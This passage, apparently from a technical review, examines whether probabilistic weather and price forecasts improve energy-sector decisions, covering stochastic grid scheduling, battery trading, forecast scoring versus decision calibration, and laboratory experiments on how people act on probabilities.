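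The saving would probably be much smaller on a real grid. In the model, the conventional market cut off 318 GWh of demand out of 140 TWh in 2021, compared with 1.5 GWh in the stochastic market. Real operators hold reserves to prevent cuts on that scale, but the modelled conventional market seems to have had none. At the model's highest price for lost demand, 200 euros per MWh, avoiding those cuts would be worth up to 0.45 euros per MWh of total demand, which is more than the entire saving.

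*Stochastic Optimal Power Flow for Real-Time Management of Distributed Renewable Generation* (2021) describes a longer project, funded by the US government agency ARPA-E, that used data from real grids. It began with PJM, which operates a large grid in the eastern United States. The researchers added artificial wind farms to a model with more than 10,000 nodes and ran simulations. Stochastic dispatch cut costs by 3.6% with 12 cases, and by 6.2% with 144 cases that combined 16 wind scenarios with 9 plant failures. These figures cover only one hour on a grid with far more wind than PJM had, and part of the larger saving comes from preparing for plant failures rather than weather.

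The project then moved to MISO, which had more wind power and more trouble with uncertainty. MISO's software looks three hours ahead and recommends which plants operators should start. The researchers built a stochastic version of it, described in *Stochastic Look-Ahead Commitment* (Knueven, Faqiry and colleagues, 2023). The first stage fixes only the starts that operators can't delay any longer. All other decisions, including starts that can wait, belong to the second stage and can differ between scenarios. This avoids committing a plant now when a better forecast will arrive before the decision is due.

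MISO chose 15 difficult days from 2018 and 2019 that had extreme heat, extreme cold or many last-minute plant starts. The software used 40 scenarios of wind, demand and trade with neighbouring grids, and replanned every 15 minutes through each day. The researchers compared it with the ordinary software, run with either MISO's own point forecast or a more accurate one from the project. The second forecast makes the comparison fairer by separating the benefit of using scenarios from that of a better central forecast.

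The stochastic version did better only when the grid was under particular strain. Its most common benefit was fewer violations of reserve requirements and power line limits, sometimes at a higher cost. Occasionally it lowered production costs by up to 5%, and at other times it cost about 0.01% more than the ordinary version. Since MISO had picked all 15 days for their difficulty, the average saving over a full year would be far below 5%. The simulated baseline also had no human operators, who tend to start extra plants on uncertain days. The results support Knueven and colleagues' cautious conclusion that the method "may bring economic and reliability benefits".

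### Battery trading tests price forecasts, not weather forecasts

Battery owners also have to plan over several hours, and researchers often use battery trading to show what probabilistic forecasts are worth. The owner buys power in a cheap hour of the day-ahead market and sells it in an expensive one. The two main studies from 2026 test uncertainty in electricity prices. Weather affects those prices, but neither study uses a weather ensemble.

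Many earlier studies used a quantile-based strategy. The trader uses the median forecast to choose an hour to buy and an hour to sell. A high quantile of the forecast for the buying hour sets the maximum buying price, and a low quantile for the selling hour sets the minimum selling price. In the simplest version, either both trades go through or neither does. Hirsch and Ziel (2026), in *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies*, prove that this strategy doesn't reward honest forecasts.

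One of their simulated cases shows why. The buying price averages 50 euros per MWh and the selling price 100, each with a standard deviation of 10. Suppose the two prices are independent and the trader sets limits at the 0.9 quantile of the buying price and the 0.1 quantile of the selling price. With a perfectly calibrated forecast, the limits are 63 euros for buying and 87 for selling, and both trades go through 81% of the time. Ignoring battery losses, the average profit is about 44 euros. If the forecaster doubles the stated spread, the limits move to 76 and 74 euros and almost every trade goes through. The average profit rises to about 50 euros because the calibrated limits mostly blocked profitable trades. When the gap between the prices is small and prices are volatile, the exaggerated forecast can lose money because it lets unprofitable trades through. Ranking forecasts by this strategy's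 profits may therefore put a miscalibrated forecast above a calibrated one.

The strategy's other flaw is that it treats each hour separately. If the two prices in the example always rose and fell together, every trade would earn exactly 50 euros. The honest limits would still block 20% of the trades, because the buying price would be too high on some days and the selling price too low on others. Real electricity prices tend to move together within a day.

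Hirsch and Ziel recommend optimising over complete price scenarios, but a trader may not need the probabilities. If a battery commits to its trades in advance, its profit is its sales revenue minus its purchase costs, so its expected profit depends only on the average price in each hour across the scenarios. A trader who wants the highest expected profit then needs only a point forecast of those averages, and planning over many scenarios adds nothing to expected profit (the value of the stochastic solution is zero).

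Probabilities become useful when the trader wants to limit losses. Hirsch and Ziel tested this on German prices from the end of 2018 to the end of 2023. Two of their models had identical distributions for each hour, but the hours were independent in one and followed past correlations in the other. For the most cautious trader, the actual frequency of bad days differed from the forecast frequency by roughly 12 to 15 percentage points with the independent model and 6 to 9 with the correlated one. Profit alone would not have revealed such errors, since the model that earned the most for the two more cautious types of trader led to bad days 11 to 23 percentage points more often than forecast.

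*From electricity prices to profits* (Weron and Maciejowska, 2026) examines a different use of probabilities, deciding when not to trade. It simulates a 1 MWh battery in Germany and Spain from 2022 to 2024. With the point forecast, the battery traded whenever the predicted profit was positive. With a probabilistic forecast, it stayed idle if the chance of a loss exceeded a threshold. The table gives profits as a percentage of those possible with perfect foresight, with and without a cost of 40 euros per MWh, about the grid fee for a large industrial user in Germany.

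| Forecast | Germany, no cost | Spain, no cost | Germany, €40 cost | Spain, €40 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | 90.4 | 87.6 | 83.0 | 61.4 |
| Same model with its past errors added | 90.0 | 86.6 | 83.8 | 64.1 |
| Weron and Maciejowska's new method | 90.9 | 86.7 | 85.5 | 67.0 |

Without the extra cost, trading was profitable on almost every day, so using probabilities brought no clear gain. With the cost, the new method earned 2.5 percentage points more than the point forecast in Germany and 5.5 more in Spain, and its losses on bad days were smaller.

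Some of this gain comes from a better central forecast rather than from knowing the uncertainty, because the new method averages several forecasts. The middle row better isolates the effect of the probabilities, and it shows a gain of only 0.7 points in Germany and 2.6 in Spain. Even these figures are optimistic, because Weron and Maciejowska used the threshold that turned out to be most profitable for each method. Both probabilistic methods in the table also combine point forecasts with historical errors, so the study doesn't measure the value of a spread that changes with the weather.

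One of the other methods Weron and Maciejowska tested forecast each hour separately. When they combined the hours as if they were independent, the 95% ranges for profit were too wide, containing the outcome 96% to 98% of the time, even though the ranges for hourly prices were slightly too narrow. Prices that move together make the gap between two hours more predictable. Dependence had the opposite effect in the shortfall example, where a battery needed more charge if bad hours came together. Ignoring dependence can therefore make a plan too cautious or too risky, depending on the decision.

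### Computing time, market rules and simpler methods

Each scenario adds another copy of the second-stage problem, which can make a model of a large grid slow to solve. MISO's test used progressive hedging, which solves the scenarios separately and in parallel, then penalises differences between their first-stage decisions until those decisions match. On a server with 32 processor cores, all 1,436 runs finished within the 15-minute limit, and all but four came within 0.1% of the lowest possible cost. Computing time was therefore no obstacle to planning three hours ahead with 40 scenarios, although a full day-ahead market is a larger problem to solve.

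Planners can also replace a large set of scenarios with a few representative ones. Researchers are still studying how to choose them, as in *Scenario Reduction for the Two-Stage Stochastic Unit Commitment Problem* (2025). A reduced set may omit the rare scenario that causes a shortage. On the cloudy day in March, even a set of 31 scenarios included none as low as the actual outcome.

Market rules may be harder to change than software. A day-ahead market pays plants according to one schedule and one set of prices. In the worked example, the operator commits 200 MW of slow plant for an expected net load of 150 MW. The last 50 MW has no buyer a day ahead and earns nothing on days when net load is low, so someone has to pay its owner to keep it ready. Market participants, who already find the software opaque, would also have to accept results that depend on the operator's choice of scenarios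 and probabilities.

MISO's project avoided this problem by advising operators without changing the market. A MISO presentation published by the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG) describes a similar division, in which the day-ahead and real-time markets each used a single forecast and the reliability checks between them added some scenario analysis. Stochastic commitment was still at the research stage. According to ARPA-E, the main remaining barrier is persuading operators that the method is sound and that they can use its results.

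Robust optimisation needs no probabilities. The operator chooses a range of possible net loads and finds the schedule with the lowest cost in the worst case within that range. In the example, it would commit 200 MW and pay 6,000 dollars whether the chance of a high net load was 50% or 1%. At 50% that is the best plan, but at 1% committing 100 MW would cost only 3,100 dollars on average. If the range comes from an ensemble, the method still relies on the ensemble being well calibrated. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Applying robust optimization to MISO Look-Ahead commitment*, found the method promising for MISO but not yet practical.

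A compromise is to run the scenarios separately and turn the results into reserve requirements for the existing market software. The PJM part of the ARPA-E project designed an advisory tool to do this. It keeps one schedule and one set of prices, and can show operators how much reserve they need and where. It can't preserve every link between hours, so it suits a grid of flexible gas plants better than one that depends on batteries. An operator could also use its ordinary software on most days and run the full stochastic version only when the grid is likely to be strained, because MISO's tests showed a benefit only at those times.

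## Do statistically better forecasts lead to better decisions?

Statistically better forecasts often lead to better decisions. In the 2024 trading competition, most of the best forecasters were also among the best traders. But a forecast can have a better CRPS than another and still cost its user more, because CRPS measures errors across the whole range of outcomes, while a decision usually depends on a small part of that range.

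### CRPS as a sum over thresholds

The usual score for a yes/no forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. *Statistical post-processing of heat index ensemble forecasts* (2020) gives the Brier score for a single threshold $z$ and notes that adding it up over all thresholds produces the CRPS:

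$$\mathrm{BS}_z=\big(F(z)-\mathbb{1}\{z\ge y\}\big)^2,\qquad \mathrm{CRPS}=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\mathrm{BS}_z\,dz.$$

The score weights every megawatt of the output range equally, so an error in the probability that a solar farm will produce more than 80 MW worsens the score as much as an equal error for the 30 MW threshold.

Suppose the supplier with the backup plant runs short whenever its solar farm delivers less than 30 MW. Over 200 days, the farm delivers 20 MW on 10 foggy days, 50 MW on 95 cloudy days and 90 MW on 95 sunny days. A "cloud forecast" distinguishes sunny from cloudy days but gives no warning of fog. It gives a 95% chance of 50 MW on half the days and a 95% chance of 90 MW on the other half, with a 5% chance of 20 MW every day. A "fog forecast" gives a 50% chance of fog on 20 days and no chance on the other 180. It doesn't distinguish sunny from cloudy days, so it splits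 the remaining probability equally between 50 and 90 MW. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

| | Cloud forecast | Fog forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score, thresholds from 20 to 50 MW | 0.048 | 0.025 |
| Average Brier score, thresholds from 50 to 90 MW | 0.024 | 0.244 |
| CRPS (MW) | 2.4 | 10.5 |
| Supplier's cost over 200 days (thousand dollars) | 1,000 | 200 |
| Relative economic value | 0 | 0.89 |

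The CRPS is 30 times the first row plus 40 times the second, so the cloud forecast scores much better. But the cloud forecast always puts the risk of a shortage at 5%, below the supplier's threshold of 10%, so the supplier never starts the plant and suffers all ten shortages. With the fog forecast, the supplier runs the plant on 20 days and avoids all ten. Whether the farm delivers 50 or 90 MW makes no difference to this supplier, but a trader selling the farm's output would much prefer the cloud forecast.

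This reversal can happen because each forecast contains information that the other lacks. If a new calibrated forecast contains all the information in the old one and more, every user who follows it will do at least as well on average.

A forecaster who knows the user's thresholds can give them more weight. The threshold-weighted CRPS multiplies the Brier score at each threshold by a weight $w(z)$ before adding up:

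$$\mathrm{twCRPS}=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w(z)\,\mathrm{BS}_z\,dz.$$

With a weight of 1 below 40 MW and 0 above it, the cloud forecast scores 0.95 and the fog forecast 0.5, which matches the supplier's ranking. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) uses this score to compare heavy-rain forecasts from an AI model and a physics-based model, and notes that the right weights depend on the user's decision thresholds.

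Even at the right threshold, the Brier score may not reflect the user's costs. Consider users who each lose 1 if an unprotected event happens and pay $\alpha$ for protection. Given a probability $p$, a user pays $\alpha$ if $p>\alpha$, and otherwise pays the outcome $x$, which is 1 or 0. If the users' cost-loss ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1, their average cost is

$$\int_0^p \alpha\,d\alpha+(1-p)\,x=\tfrac12(p-x)^2+\tfrac12x.$$

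The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the forecast with the lower Brier score costs this imaginary population less. CRPS also assumes that the population is spread evenly over every output threshold. Real users are not spread this evenly. The estimated cost-loss ratios quoted earlier, from drying raisins to gritting roads, are all 0.125 or lower, so most of the imaginary users have higher protection costs relative to their potential losses than any of these real users.

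### Decision calibration

A user can calculate the expected cost of a decision from a forecast. If the supplier leaves its plant off on 100 days that each have a stated shortage risk of 5%, it should expect five shortages and a loss of 500,000 dollars. A forecast is decision-calibrated if this expected cost equals, on average, the cost the user incurs. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced the idea in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*.

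Let $c(a,y)$ be the cost of action $a$ when the outcome is $y$, and let $a^*(F)$ be the action with the lowest expected cost under the forecast $F$. The expected cost, the incurred cost and the gap between them are

$$C_{\text{exp}}=\overline{\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim F}\,c(a^*(F),Y)},\qquad C_{\text{obs}}=\overline{c(a^*(F),y)},\qquad C_{\text{gap}}=|C_{\text{exp}}-C_{\text{obs}}|,$$

where the bars denote averages over all forecasts. The user can calculate the expected cost before the weather arrives, which makes it useful for budgets and insurance.

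A forecast can have a small gap between expected and incurred cost without being valuable. With the cloud forecast, the supplier expects to pay 1 million dollars and does, so the gap is zero but the supplier still pays 1 million dollars. A user therefore wants both a small gap and a low incurred cost. The lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) make the same distinction between calibration and accuracy.

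Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. In the earlier example, the supplier faced a 40% risk on ten days and a 2% risk on 90. If the forecaster states 4% on the risky days and 6% on the others, the supplier never acts. It expects 5.8 shortages and has 5.8 on average, so the gap is zero. With the true probabilities, it would have paid an average of 280,000 dollars instead of 580,000.

Zhao and colleagues' definition is stricter than this single comparison. It covers a set of cost functions and requires that the user can correctly calculate the cost of other decision rules, including rules that aren't the best for that user. For example, the fault in the forecast becomes visible if the supplier considers acting whenever the stated risk exceeds 5%. It would run the plant on the 90 safe days and expect 0.4 uncovered shortages on the other ten, when the true figure is 4.

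Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025) prove in *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* that, for yes/no events, decision calibration at every cost-loss ratio is equivalent to ordinary calibration. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) describes the benefits of such calibration to any user as "no surprises" and "no regrets". "No surprises" means that the user's average cost matches what the forecast implied, and "no regrets" means that no other way of acting on the stated probabilities would have cost less.

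Full calibration is much more demanding when the outcome can take any value, as power output can. Whenever the forecaster issues a particular distribution, the outcomes on those occasions must follow it. This would make the forecast reliable for every decision, but it's almost impossible to check because a 50-member ensemble hardly ever produces the same distribution twice. The rank histogram and the ratio of spread to error average over all days, so a forecast can pass both tests and still be wrong in particular kinds of weather. Decision calibration is easier to check because it compares only two average costs. It also ignores errors that don't matter to the user. For example, the supplier's forecast must give the right probability of output below 30 MW, but it can be wrong about how likely different outputs above 30 MW are.

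### Frost, heat and wind power in 2021

Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, were the first to apply decision calibration to modern weather models. They compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with ArchesWeatherGen, a diffusion-based AI model like GenCast. Using 50 members from each model's forecasts for 2021, they simulated users in Europe who always chose the action with the lowest expected cost.

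In the frost task, a grower decides whether to protect a crop. Without protection, the grower loses everything if the temperature falls to a threshold $\theta$ or below and nothing if it stays at least 3°C above $\theta$, with a straight line in between. With protection, the costs are reversed, so the grower pays most when the protection proves unnecessary. A cost ratio $r$ between 0 and 1 sets the cost of a complete miss at $10r$ and of completely unnecessary protection at $10(1-r)$. If $d$ is the expected share of the crop lost without protection, the grower should protect when

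$$10(1-r)(1-d)<10\,r\,d,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad d>1-r.$$

A grower with $r=0.7$ therefore protects the crop when the expected loss exceeds 30% of it, which is the same decision rule as a cost-loss ratio of 0.3. Raeth and Ludwig varied $\theta$ from −4 to 4°C to represent crops with different sensitivities. The heat task has the same design, but the decision-maker is a city that can protect vulnerable people, and the thresholds range from 30 to 38°C.

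In the wind task, the owner of an offshore wind farm promises to deliver a multiple of 10% of full output, or switches the turbines off. A larger promise earns more, but the owner has to buy expensive power to cover any shortfall. If the wind could produce more than promised, the owner cuts output and pays no penalty. Raeth and Ludwig tested shortfall penalties of 2, 3 and 4. A higher penalty makes a smaller promise the best choice, as it does under the two-price rule for imbalances.

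The results differed by task:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Frost protection | The model with the smaller cost gap changed with the temperature threshold and the cost ratio |
| Heat protection | Differences between the models appeared only when costs were compared, not in the standard calibration measures |
| Wind power | The models differed little in either cost gap or incurred cost; the AI model's incurred costs were slightly lower |

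At a heat threshold of 36°C, the two models led to identical costs in much of central Europe because it never got hot enough for either model's forecasts to trigger protection. Comparing costs provides no information about the forecasts in places where the decision never changes.

For wind power one day ahead, the AI model had better decision calibration at the highest penalty. Three days ahead, the map showing which model had the smaller cost gap looked similar for all three penalties, and it differed more from the map of better CRPS than it had one day ahead. Raeth and Ludwig note that even a small percentage saving can be a large sum for a big wind farm. They suspect that CRPS is a better guide when a task requires decisions across the whole range of outcomes and penalises errors similarly across that range. That would explain why wind power produced fewer surprises than frost. If they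 are right, CRPS should be more reliable for choosing a forecast for selling power than for choosing one for setting reserves, which depend on the extremes.

The study is better evidence about expected costs than about bad decisions. Its main results concern the cost gap, and a change in how models rank on that gap doesn't mean that users of the lower-ranked model paid more. For a user who only wants to minimise spending, the relevant measure is incurred cost, which Raeth and Ludwig report mostly in an appendix.

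Simple bias could also explain some of the changes in ranking. A forecast that is slightly too warm misses frosts, which is expensive for a grower with cheap protection and a valuable crop. One that is slightly too cold leads growers to protect crops unnecessarily, which hurts those whose protection is expensive. If two models have opposite biases, these two kinds of grower will rank them in opposite orders. Raeth and Ludwig discuss this effect and treat bias as a legitimate part of a forecast's quality. But users can often remove bias with statistical correction, so an energy company should correct both forecasts for its own site before comparing the costs that result from using them.

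Raeth and Ludwig invented their cost functions because they could not find any published ones for weather decisions. They suggest that real ones are often commercially or politically sensitive. The grid points are 1.5° apart, or about 170 km from north to south, which is far too coarse for a frosty valley or a single wind farm. They estimated winds at 120 metres by adding a fixed 28% to winds at 10 metres, then used an idealised curve to calculate the power. They also checked the two models' forecasts against different reference data, so small differences between the models, such as those for wind power, may come entirely from the reference data. The study tested only one AI model over one year, so it provides limited evidence about GenCast or FGN, whose calibration other researchers have tested more closely.

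### Training a forecast on the cost of its decisions

If the user's costs are known, a forecaster can build them into the model from the start. *Structured Differentiable Optimization for Efficient Decision-focused Learning in Power Systems* (2026) calls the ordinary approach accuracy-based learning. It adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise the average squared error and only then passes the forecast to the software that schedules the grid. Decision-focused learning puts the scheduling step inside the training. For each past case, the computer makes a forecast $f_\theta(x)$ from the inputs $x$, finds the best action for it and calculates what that action would have cost given the actual outcome. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the average cost:

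$$\min_\theta\;\overline{c\big(a^*(f_\theta(x)),\,y\big)}.$$

The simplest version is quantile regression on imbalance costs, which wind producers have used since the 2000s. Training is harder for a whole grid because a small change in the forecast often leaves the schedule unchanged, while a slightly larger one switches on a plant, so the training algorithm can't determine which way to adjust the parameters. Researchers usually replace the scheduling problem with a smoother approximation. Solving the scheduling problem again for every training case also takes a lot of computing.

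*Frequency-Calibrated Decision-Focused Learning for BESS Dispatch Under Renewable Uncertainty* (2026) argues for this approach on the grounds that no forecasting model is perfect, so training has to prioritize accuracy in some situations over others. Squared error treats a 10 MW miss the same at any hour. For the owner of a battery energy storage system (BESS), that miss may be harmless in the morning but leave the battery empty for the evening if it happens in the afternoon. Scoring errors hour by hour also ignores the links between hours that storage depends on.

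The earlier example shows both the benefit and the danger. Slow plants cost 30 dollars per MW, fast backup costs 100 dollars per MW, and net load is equally likely to be 100 or 200 MW. Suppose the operator commits the amount given by a single-valued forecast. The last column shows the results if the backup price later falls to 40 dollars per MW.

| Forecast | Mean squared error (MW²) | Average cost, backup at 100 dollars | Average cost, backup at 40 dollars |
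|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on squared error: 150 MW | 2,500 | 7,000 | 5,500 |
| Trained on cost at the old price: 200 MW | 5,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Both outcomes with their probabilities | – | 6,000 | 5,000 |

The cost-trained forecast has twice the squared error but saves 1,000 dollars a day at the old price. At the new price it's the most expensive of the three, because it was trained on the old one. An operator with the full distribution recalculates using the new price and commits 100 MW. Giving the model current prices as an input reduces this problem, but the model can learn only from the range of prices and the market rules in its training data. Those rules can change, as California's reserve rules did in 2023 and 2026.

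Training on cost also requires a sensible decision rule. The popular battery-trading strategy can reward an exaggerated spread, so a model trained with it would learn to produce forecasts with too much spread.

Reported gains are encouraging but mostly come from small test problems. *The Operational Value of Spatial Dependence in Renewable Forecast Scenarios* (2026) describes work by Zhang and colleagues on a virtual power plant, a group of small generators and storage units run as one. Forecasts trained for operating value led to lower dispatch costs than those trained for accuracy. The paper also describes a test by Zhou and colleagues that kept the decision-focused training the same and compared forecasts trained jointly with those trained independently. Joint training added 0.34 to 1.66 percentage points to the improvement, so the links between forecasts matter even when training targets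 the decision.

A forecasting model can also lead to higher profits without clearly better statistical scores, even when it isn't trained specifically for trading. Chen, Lerch and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic intraday electricity price forecasting using generative machine learning*, tested three methods of forecasting the path of German intraday prices over 200 days in 2019. Their neural network was only competitive with the two established methods on statistical scores, but its price paths led to higher trading profits. They trained it on a score for whole paths and also experimented with a training target designed for trading.

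A forecast trained for one user may be bad for another. The 200 MW forecast would mislead a trader who wanted to know the average net load. The conflict is sharpest when several companies have to share a forecast. Wen and Pinson studied wind farms that trade through a common manager, whose forecast for the total has to equal the sum of the farms' forecasts. Methods that adjust all the forecasts to minimise the overall error can raise some farms' costs even as they lower the total. Wen and Pinson instead chose the adjustment that maximised the product of the farms' gains,

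$$\prod_i\big(\text{profit}_i^{\text{joint}}-\text{profit}_i^{\text{separate}}\big),$$

while requiring every gain to be positive. A product falls to zero if any one farm gains nothing, so the method can't sacrifice one farm for the others. In tests with Danish market data and wind data from an American dataset, every farm's profit rose. But the method works only for users whose costs the forecaster knows, which rules it out for a public weather service with thousands of users.

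A less drastic option is to keep the forecast distribution unchanged and adapt only the final calculation to the user. *Economics of physics-based solar forecasting in power system day-ahead scheduling* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies this to solar plants that must submit a single-valued forecast to the grid operator and pay a penalty for errors. The owner should submit the mean of the distribution if the penalty depends on the squared error, and the median if it depends on the absolute error. In a simulation of a small test grid with solar power and a battery, this reduced both the owners' penalties and the operator's need for reserves. When prices or rules change, the owner only has to update the final calculation. Decision-focused training is most attractive for a single plant with stable costs and plenty of past data, while a calibrated distribution is safer where users differ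 or rules are likely to change.

### When mistakes build up

All these methods evaluate each day separately, but a second mistake can cause greater losses than the first. *Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes* (Olivetti, Messori and colleagues, 2026) extends relative economic value to account for this. It adds a penalty for repeated misses, because damage grows when one extreme follows another, and a penalty for repeated false alarms, because people stop trusting the warnings.

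Suppose two forecasts each miss four of the supplier's shortages, one on scattered days and the other on four days in a row. At 100,000 dollars per missed shortage, each set of misses costs 400,000 dollars. But if a miss the day after another costs twice as much, perhaps because the supplier's batteries are already empty, the four consecutive misses cost 700,000 dollars. CRPS and the ordinary measure of economic value can't distinguish between the two forecasts, because neither depends on the order of the days.

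The penalty for false alarms conflicts with the cost-loss rule, under which a user with cheap protection accepts many false alarms. If repeated false alarms do additional harm, the user should wait for a higher probability before acting. Waiting makes sense for public warnings, but much less sense for a company whose software starts the plant automatically.

Olivetti and colleagues compared ECMWF's single physics-based forecast with its single AI forecast in cities exposed to natural hazards. According to their *Reproducibility package for Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* (2026), the test used temperature and 10-metre wind five days ahead, over about a year from March 2024. In some cities in southern Europe, the physics-based model caught more extreme events, so it was the better choice where protection was cheap. The AI model raised fewer false alarms and was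 better where protection was expensive. This pattern follows from the cost-loss formulas even without the new penalties, since a miss matters more when protection is cheap.

The size of the penalties considerably changed the forecasts' estimated value and often led to different conclusions from those based on meteorological scores alone. A news summary, Devdiscourse's *AI and Traditional Forecasts Deliver Different Economic Benefits, Study Finds*, reports that the tests covered 12 cities in Asia and southern Europe, and that costs doubled or quadrupled after repeated errors. Wind forecasts were generally worth less than temperature forecasts, and under the steepest penalties they sometimes had no value.

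The study assumed these penalties rather than estimating them from actual losses. World Bank staff reproduced the results by rerunning the code, which confirms the calculations but not the assumptions. The comparison also used single forecasts, so it doesn't show how an ensemble would perform if users could adjust their probability threshold after a run of misses or false alarms.

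## What do people do when they are given probabilities?

The calculations so far assume a user who always picks the action with the lowest expected cost. A real operator may misread a probability, ignore it, or stop believing the forecast after an expensive false alarm. Researchers have studied this mainly with games in which players salt a road, open a flood gate or sell a wind farm's output. The evidence is strongest on whether probabilities help people make better choices, which is a separate matter from whether people understand them or continue to trust them.

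### Do people understand the numbers?

*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) reviews some psychological reasons for pessimism about how people use probabilities. People tend to gamble when every option is a loss. Running a backup plant is a certain small loss that avoids a possible large one, so this tendency favours leaving it off. People also often treat small probabilities as zero, especially when they learn them from experience. An operator who has worked 20 days, each with a 5% risk of a shortage, has a 36% chance of never having seen one.

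Experiments with weather forecasts are more encouraging. In *A laboratory-based study of understanding of uncertainty*, Roulston and Kaplan (2009) paid undergraduates for correctly choosing the more likely of two temperature events. Whatever their subject, students who saw ranges around the forecast did better than those who saw only the expected temperature.

According to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, participants could use numerical probabilities to tell situations that needed a precaution from those that didn't. Their decisions still weren't economically optimal, and they might not have been able to explain probability theory. The wording of the forecast also affected their decisions. When it compared the odds of a rare, destructive event with the usual odds, people tended to take precautions whenever the odds were higher than usual. But a risk ten times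 the usual 0.1% is still only 1%, well below most users' threshold for acting.

### Do they choose better?

In *A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information*, Roulston, Bolton and colleagues (2006) had 51 university students run a road maintenance company in three games of 30 nights each. Salting the roads cost 1,000 tokens a night. Failing to salt on a freezing night cost between 2,000 and 10,000 tokens, depending on the day of the week, so the cost-loss ratio ranged from 0.5 down to 0.1. The students earned one dollar for every 1,000 tokens they had left at the end of a randomly chosen game.

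Every student saw the same temperature forecasts. Besides these, the first group knew only that the error averaged about 2°F and that the temperature would fall within that distance of the forecast two times in three. They had a point forecast with historical errors, so the experiment is a fair test of the value of each night's own spread.

| Information given | Students | Expected profit (tokens) | Variance of profit (millions) | Actual profit (tokens) |
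|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast and average error | 17 | 14,180 | 46.4 | 14,530 |
| The same, plus that night's expected error | 19 | 15,590 | 32.0 | 14,530 |
| The same, plus the chance of freezing | 15 | 15,840 | 33.8 | 14,690 |

Expected profit measures how good each decision was when the student made it, before luck affected the result. Knowing each night's expected error raised expected profit by 10% and cut the variance, a measure of risk, by 31%. Also knowing the chance of freezing brought no significant further gain.

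The benefit was clear in the first game and weak by the third. Students may have learned from experience, but the later forecasts also gave them fewer chances to benefit. Following the cost-loss rule would have led to a different decision from salting whenever the forecast was within 2°F of freezing on six nights in the first game, two in the second and three in the third.

Over 90 nights, about the length of a winter, the better decisions earned almost no extra profit in practice because luck offset their advantage. A company that ran a trial of that length and judged the forecasts by its profits would have wrongly concluded that the uncertainty information was worthless.

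Ramos, van Andel and Pappenberger (2013), in *Do probabilistic forecasts lead to better decisions?*, ran a flood game with 98 people at a conference session on ensemble forecasting. Opening a gate to divert the river cost 2,000 tokens, and a flooded town cost 7,000, so players should have opened the gate when the chance of a flood exceeded 29%. They played six cases with the forecast river level, its error and the chance of a flood. They then played the same six in a different order, four of them with only the forecast level. In all four, keeping the gate closed had the lower expected cost.

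| Forecast level (flood above 3.9 m) | Chance of flood | Opened the gate, with uncertainty | Opened the gate, level only | Extra expected cost of opening (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.81 ± 0.07 m | 10% | 6% | 83% | 1,318 |
| 3.71 ± 0.16 m | 13% | 7% | 62% | 1,123 |
| 3.58 ± 0.37 m | 20% | 24% | 12% | 593 |
| 3.52 ± 0.51 m | 24% | 45% | 10% | 349 |

Players opened the gate more often as the risk rose when they had the uncertainty information. Without it, they responded to the forecast level, so they were most cautious when the risk was lowest. They still made mistakes with the full information, but mostly when the risk was close to the threshold and a mistake cost little. Ramos and colleagues judged decisions by whether a flood followed. The majority was right in four of the first game's six cases by that standard, and in all six by the cost-loss rule.

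Players finished the second game with an average of 3,000 fewer tokens than the first, and 72 of the 98 did worse. The comparison is less fair than the road-salting one because the players did not know how large the errors usually were in the four cases that showed only the level. They also played for imaginary money and in a fixed order, and a flood in the first round of the second game may have made them more cautious.

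The experiment closest to energy trading concerns an offshore wind farm in a storm. Players chose between selling all of its output and selling half, knowing that the turbines might shut down in high wind. Selling everything earned 5,000 euros if the turbines kept running and lost 5,000 if they stopped. Selling half earned 2,500 or nothing. If $p$ is the chance of a shutdown, selling half is the better choice when

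$$2500(1-p)>5000(1-p)-5000p,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\tfrac13.$$

Players in a forecast game made a decision in each of 12 real forecast situations, first using three wind power forecasts and one wind speed forecast. They then saw percentiles from a 75-member ensemble and could change their decision. *Decision-making in energy markets under uncertainty* (Bessa, 2022) reports that 105 participants from the energy industry earned slightly more with the ensemble. In one situation, 48% of them changed their decision. In earlier results from *Forecast Games and Experiments Initiative* (Möhrlen and Fleischhut, 2020), 120 anonymous players changed their decisions in 18% of situations. The best scores were 27,500 euros with the ensemble and 25,000 euros without it.

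Players always saw the ensemble second, so some of the gain may come from looking at the same case twice. This order could also understate the benefit, since people are often reluctant to abandon a decision they have already made. The first set of forecasts was also a weak baseline, because it included no historical errors and averaged wind speed over the ensemble, which smooths away the peaks that cause shutdowns. Möhrlen and Fleischhut caution that this was "not yet a structured experiment". A second version, still open to players in September 2022, is a better test because it shows each kind of forecast separately and in random order.

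People seem to agree more when they can see the risk, so in companies whose staff work in shifts, decisions may depend less on who is on duty. Möhrlen, Giebel and colleagues (2022), in *How do Humans decide under Wind Power Forecast Uncertainty*, found that the range of the middle half of players' final balances was a third narrower with the ensemble. In the flood game, players produced 14 different sequences of decisions with full uncertainty information, compared with 20 in the second game.

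### Do they keep trusting the forecast?

In the second flood game, 86 players left the gate closed in the first round and lost 7,000 tokens. In the next round, 72 of them opened it, although the chance of a flood was only 10%. This is what one would expect if they were reacting to their last mistake, but they couldn't see the probability, and the higher forecast level could also have led them to open the gate.

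*The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, a 2011 conference abstract by LeClerc and Joslyn, reports that participants grew reluctant to act on forecasts as the forecasts became less accurate, but less so if the forecasts included uncertainty estimates. Participants also trusted forecasts with these estimates more.

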